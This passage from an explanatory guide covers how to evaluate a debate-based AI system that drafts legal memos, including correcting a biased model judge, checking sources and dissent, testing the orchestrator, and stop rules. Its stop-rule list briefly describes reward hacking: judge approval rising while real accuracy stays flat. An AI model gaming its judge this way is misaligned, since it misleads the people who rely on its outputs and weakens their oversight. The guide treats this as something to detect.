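The coefficient's numerator is the product of the two cells with correct verdicts minus the product of the two cells with mistakes. The denominator is calculated from the row and column totals. For a judge that accepts everything, the fraction is 0/0, which statisticians conventionally count as 0. The coefficient still varies somewhat with the share of correct memos, so a report should also give both error rates.

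### Calibration and the performance gap

Calibration measures whether verdicts given with 70% confidence turn out right 70% of the time. A common summary, the expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = Σ (share of verdicts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose the judge gives 120 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 108 right, or 90%. It gives the other 80 with 70% confidence and gets 62 right, or 77.5%. The calibration error is

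0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.075 = 0.06

or six percentage points. The judge's average confidence is 85%, exactly the same as its accuracy, so comparing the two averages would have hidden the problem. It is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

A different measure places a new method between a baseline and a ceiling, such as training with a judge alone and training on correct answers. The 45% that Kenton and colleagues report for debate training is a performance gap recovered:

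(method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline) = (0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 45%

The gap between baseline and ceiling is under five percentage points here, so small errors in the scores change the percentage a lot. If debate's score were 0.7369, the lower end of its reported interval, and the other two scores stayed the same, the percentage would be 23%. The three original scores should therefore always appear next to the percentage.

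### Correcting a biased judge

Now suppose the department runs the system on 1,000 new questions without known answers, and the judge accepts 690 of the memos. The system's accuracy isn't 69%, because the judge also accepts some wrong memos. If it accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones, and θ is the share that are right, then

0.69 = 0.95 × θ + 0.30 × (1 − θ)

θ = (0.69 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 60%

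Statisticians have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. Let p be the share of n new memos the judge accepts. Let a and f be the shares of right and wrong memos it accepts, estimated from m₁ right and m₀ wrong memos that people have labelled. The standard error is approximately

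√[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × f(1 − f)/m₀] / (a − f)

With the 120 right and 80 wrong memos in the table, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 52% to 68%. A small-sample adjustment that Lee and colleagues recommend moves the lower end to 51%. Even if the judge assessed an unlimited number of new memos, the margin of error would shrink only from 8.4 points to 7.2, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labelled sample.

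The department could also ignore the judge and use the 200 human labels directly, or combine the two. The combined estimate starts with the share of labelled memos that are right and adjusts it if the judge accepts more or fewer of the new memos than of the labelled ones:

share right in the labelled sample + λ × (share accepted of new memos − share accepted of labelled memos)

The best value of the weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth, and here it is about 0.61. All four methods use the same example.

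| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate, uncorrected | 69% | ± 2.9 points |
| Corrected acceptance rate | 60% | ± 8.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 60% | ± 6.8 points |
| Labels and judge combined | 60% | ± 5.3 points |

The figure that looks most precise is wrong. The corrected rate is less precise here than the human labels alone, which isn't unusual. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough for the correction to improve on human labels alone, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

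The right choice depends on where the labels came from. Human labels alone and the combined estimate both need a random sample of the current system's outputs. The correction can use an older or deliberately balanced sample, as long as the judge has the same error rates on the new outputs. Those rates can differ between kinds of question, so *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows separate estimates for different parts of the test set.

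### When a correction makes things worse

The judge's error rates can also differ between two systems, and then a shared correction can turn a comparison upside down. Suppose debate and voting both produce right memos 60% of the time, but debate's wrong memos are more polished and the judge accepts 40% of them instead of 30%. It then accepts 73% of debate's memos. If the department corrects that with the old error rates, it gets

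(0.73 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 66%

and credits debate with a six-point gain that doesn't exist.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case from a real test. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with error rates shared by both models put it 33 points behind. The combined method, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

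Fiedler's warning sign is a − f, the difference between the shares of right and wrong outputs the judge accepts. It is 0.65 in the contract example but was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers. The correction divides by this number, so a small value magnifies every error. The department should calculate it separately for each system it compares and make weaker claims when the values are low or far apart. Passing the check doesn't prove safety, since shared error rates also produced a false difference in mathematics, where the warning signs were mild.

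### How many labels a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove a limit on how many human labels a judge model can save. If the judge's verdicts are correct no more often than the evaluated system's answers, even the best unbiased method can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In that case, if the department would need 400 labels without a judge, it needs at least 200 with one, however many verdicts it collects.

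The saving depends on the correlation between verdicts and truth, which for yes-or-no verdicts is the same as the MCC:

largest possible saving factor = 1 / (1 − MCC²)

For the judge in the example, the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.69²) = 1.9, so 200 labels can replace at most 380. Although that judge is right more often than the system it evaluates, it can't halve the number of labels needed. In experiments with models from 2024, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

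A judge that agrees closely with human labels can still misrank systems that are more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers are used as the key. System A gets the same 80 right plus five more, and System B gets them right plus 15 more. Each extra right answer contradicts the key, so A scores 95 and B scores 85, even though B is more accurate.

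The limit assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. It rises if the judge makes far fewer mistakes than the system, for instance because it can run tests on code. The proof also assumes random sampling, although Dorner and colleagues found that sampling each kind of question separately rarely saved much more. For a strong new system with no reliable tests, the department should budget for human judges.

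### Outputs without a single right answer

A memo on whether to renegotiate a contract may have no single correct conclusion, but experts can still rate its quality against a rubric, with separate ratings for the facts, the reasoning and the advice. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) describes a rating form that would suit the department. Raters read a full court opinion and nine summaries of it, then rate how well each summary covers the facts and the legal reasoning and whether it favours one party.

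The scale should be coarse if a model does the rating. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4 scored answers from 1 to 10 but could reliably separate only three levels of quality. The paper therefore uses a scale of 0, 1 and 2. GPT-4 is an old model, but the department can easily repeat the test on its own judge. Model judges also often confuse fluency with relevance, according to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025). The department can check for this kind of confusion by damaging one quality of a memo, say by removing a key fact, and seeing whether its ratings for other qualities fall too.

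Blind comparison is often easier than rating. An expert reads two memos without knowing which system wrote them and picks the better one. Half the experts see the memos in the reverse order. Correcting the results for length afterwards is risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this made selecting the best answers slightly less accurate on one benchmark, because the longer answers there actually ranked higher. Setting a word limit before the systems write their memos avoids the problem.

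Two experts should rate at least some of the same memos. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two lawyers agree on 80% of memos and each accepts 70% of them. By chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%, so κ is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52. A low κ can mean that the rubric is vague, that a rater was careless or that reasonable lawyers disagree. The department should find out the cause before averaging the ratings.

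### Do the sources support the claims?

A memo can quote the contract word for word and still misuse it. To check for this, a reviewer splits the memo into separate claims, reads each cited passage in context and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. If the passages support 18 of 20 claims, the support rate is 90%. But the memo fails if one of the other two claims is its reason for ending the contract, so the report should also state how many unsupported claims affected the conclusion.

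A model can do the first pass if the department tests it on labelled examples. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses two collections for this kind of test, RAGTruth and LLM-AggreFact. No person audited the paper's scoring decisions, so the department has reason to have a lawyer check a sample of its own decisions.

### Does the summary keep the dissent?

Models tend to smooth over disagreement when they summarise. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of film reviews. For about 40% of the films, critics directly contradicted each other on at least one aspect. Some strong models, such as GPT-5, could preserve the disagreement while writing, but others couldn't. Results were more consistent across models when a separate procedure worked out the balance of opinion before a model wrote the summary.

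People who hold a minority view are well placed to notice when a summary leaves it out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 4,500 people each write down an opinion on a public question and then rate how well a summary represented it. It found that models under-represented minority positions. General-purpose model judges were poor substitutes for the human raters, since the correlation between their ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4.

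After a debate, the department can count how many of each side's important points the summary kept. A summary might keep five of the winning side's six points (83%) but only two of the losing side's five (40%). For a stricter test, the department can give the summary to someone who hasn't read the transcript and ask that person to state the losing side's best argument and what evidence would settle the dispute.

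When the disagreement is real, the output can record it. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes marking each provision of a document as settled or contested, and printing a minority version of equal standing beside the main text of each contested provision. The department could do the same for the meaning of the renewal, but it shouldn't invent a minority view on a question that one clause plainly answers.

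### Why lively debate proves little

A transcript full of rebuttals looks like careful work, but most measures of activity can rise while the answers get worse.

| Process measure | How to calculate it | How a bad debate can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Turns used | Count the replies | The debaters repeat themselves |
| Replies to opponents | Share of turns that name an opponent and contain a word such as "disagree" | The reply misses the point |
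| Variety of argument | Average share of distinct words that two replies don't have in common | The new material is irrelevant |
| Convergence | 1 − (variance of final forecasts / variance of first forecasts) | Everyone moves to the same mistake |
| Changes of position | Share of debaters whose last answer differs from their first | Right answers become wrong |

The formulas for replies, variety and convergence come from Zargari Marandi. Suppose three models forecast inflation of 1%, 2% and 3%, then revise their forecasts to 2.5%, 3% and 3.5% after a debate. The variance falls from 1 to 0.25, which gives a convergence of 0.75. If inflation turns out to be 2%, the debate moved the average forecast from the correct value to one percentage point too high.

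Changes of position show whether a debate improved the answers only if evaluators know which answers are right. If 30 debaters change their answers, 18 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, the debate produces a net gain of six right answers. The total would still be 30 if those two figures were reversed and the debate produced a net loss of six. The opposite pattern, in which debaters disagree openly but hardly ever change their answers, also appeared in Qian's tests.

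Process measures are still useful for finding faults. If the debaters stop replying to each other after a software update, the orchestrator may have stopped forwarding their messages. But a team that trains or selects a system for more rebuttals will probably get more rebuttals, and not necessarily better outputs, so these measures shouldn't serve as targets.

### Testing the orchestrator itself

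To measure the orchestrator's effect, the department changes one part of the process and keeps the debaters' models, versions, prompts, documents and settings the same. Comparing two complete systems can't show whether a gain came from better debaters or a better orchestrator.

To test the effect of speaking order, the department saves both opening statements and continues the debate from them twice, with a different side speaking first each time. To test the summary, it has several models summarise the same complete transcript and gives each summary to a different group of lawyers. The debaters don't run again, so their randomness can't affect the comparison. To test the orchestrating model, it has two models each orchestrate the rest of the debate from the same saved opening statements, with the same limits on rounds and cost.

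The department should compare any of these changes with a plain repeat of the debate. Suppose reversing the order changes the verdict on 36 of 200 questions, and repeating the debate unchanged alters it on 20. Order then accounts for about 16 extra changed verdicts, or 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 15 points. The department should also check whether the new verdicts are right more often than the old ones.

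To test the summary more directly, the department writes a transcript in which only the losing side cites the clause that should decide the case, and a mirror image in which the other side cites an equally decisive clause. If the orchestrator's summaries keep the clause in 19 of 20 transcripts where it supports termination but in only 12 of 20 where it opposes termination, the orchestrator is favouring termination.

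Zargari Marandi's study is a good example of a matched design, with the same events, models and random seeds in every version. Its weakness is the limited testing of the judge model, which chose the better of two drafts at every turn. The only check used five pairs in which one comment was plainly irrelevant, such as a comment about hiking. The judge passed all five, but this is little evidence that it can compare serious arguments.

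The method for reaching a final decision can vary too. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) compared voting, consensus and a judge within the same discussion framework. Consensus did better on knowledge questions, while voting and judges did better on logic. The experiments used Llama 3, an old model, so their design is more useful today than their ranking of the methods.

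### A one-page report

The template below combines parts of the lists by Fiedler and by Chehbouni and colleagues with the audit trail that Yang and colleagues recommend. The last column uses the invented contract evaluation.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answers or oversight, the users and the decision at stake | Oversight: can the company end a contract early? |
| Acceptable output | The criteria and when the team fixed them | Right answer, deciding clause and best opposing clause, fixed before the first run |
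| Test set | Size, source, labellers and their agreement | 200 settled questions, two lawyers, κ = 0.81 |
| System | Models, versions, prompts, rounds and settings | Two debaters, three rounds, full log saved |
| Baseline | Result at the same cost | Debate 60%, vote 55%, difference could be chance |
| Runs | Number per question and how the team combined them | Five, with the most common answer counted once |
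| Accuracy | Estimate and 95% interval | 60% (53% to 67%) |
| Judge errors | False acceptance, false rejection and MCC | 30% (21% to 41%), 5% (2% to 11%), 0.69 |
| Correction | Method and source of the labels | Combined estimate, labels from this system |
| Planted errors | Share caught and false alarms | 28 of 40 caught, 4 of 40 sound memos flagged |
| Sources and dissent | Claims supported, and points kept for each side | 90%; 83% and 40% |
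| Orchestrator | Verdicts changed by order and by a plain repeat | 18% and 10% |
| Missing data | Unreadable replies, refusals and ties, and how the program counted them | Three unreadable replies, counted as wrong |
| Limits | What the test didn't cover, and who could be harmed by an error | No contracts in other languages |
| Stop rule | The thresholds and the person who can act on them | Over 5% of released memos wrong; head of legal |

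This system shouldn't be deployed, because the judge accepts almost a third of wrong memos and the summaries leave out most of the losing side's case. The judge's 85% accuracy would have looked reassuring if reported alone.

### Signs that a system should stop

The department should choose its thresholds before the system starts work, because people find reasons to tolerate a fault once they depend on the output. It should stop the system or return to an earlier version in any of these situations:

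- The judge's approval keeps rising while accuracy on fresh human-labelled outputs stays flat or falls.
- The judge's MCC falls over several samples of similar difficulty. Kenton and colleagues use this fall as their working definition of reward hacking.
- Errors in released outputs exceed the agreed limit by more than chance can easily explain. With a limit of 5%, ten or more wrong memos in a random sample of 100 would occur less than 3% of the time if the system were within the limit.
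- Critics miss planted errors that they used to catch.
- Reversing the order or replacing the summary changes far more verdicts than a plain repeat does.
- Someone finds an invented quotation in a released memo, or a decisive objection that the orchestrator left out.
- The log has gaps, or a developer has changed one of the models and nobody has repeated the tests.

A single invented quotation or missing log is enough reason to act without a statistical test. The department can go back to an earlier version only if it has kept that version's models, prompts and software, and a developer may have withdrawn the model. In that case, lawyers have to take over the work until a replacement passes the same evaluation. They should also recheck the memos released since the last good sample, starting with any termination notice that the company can still withdraw.
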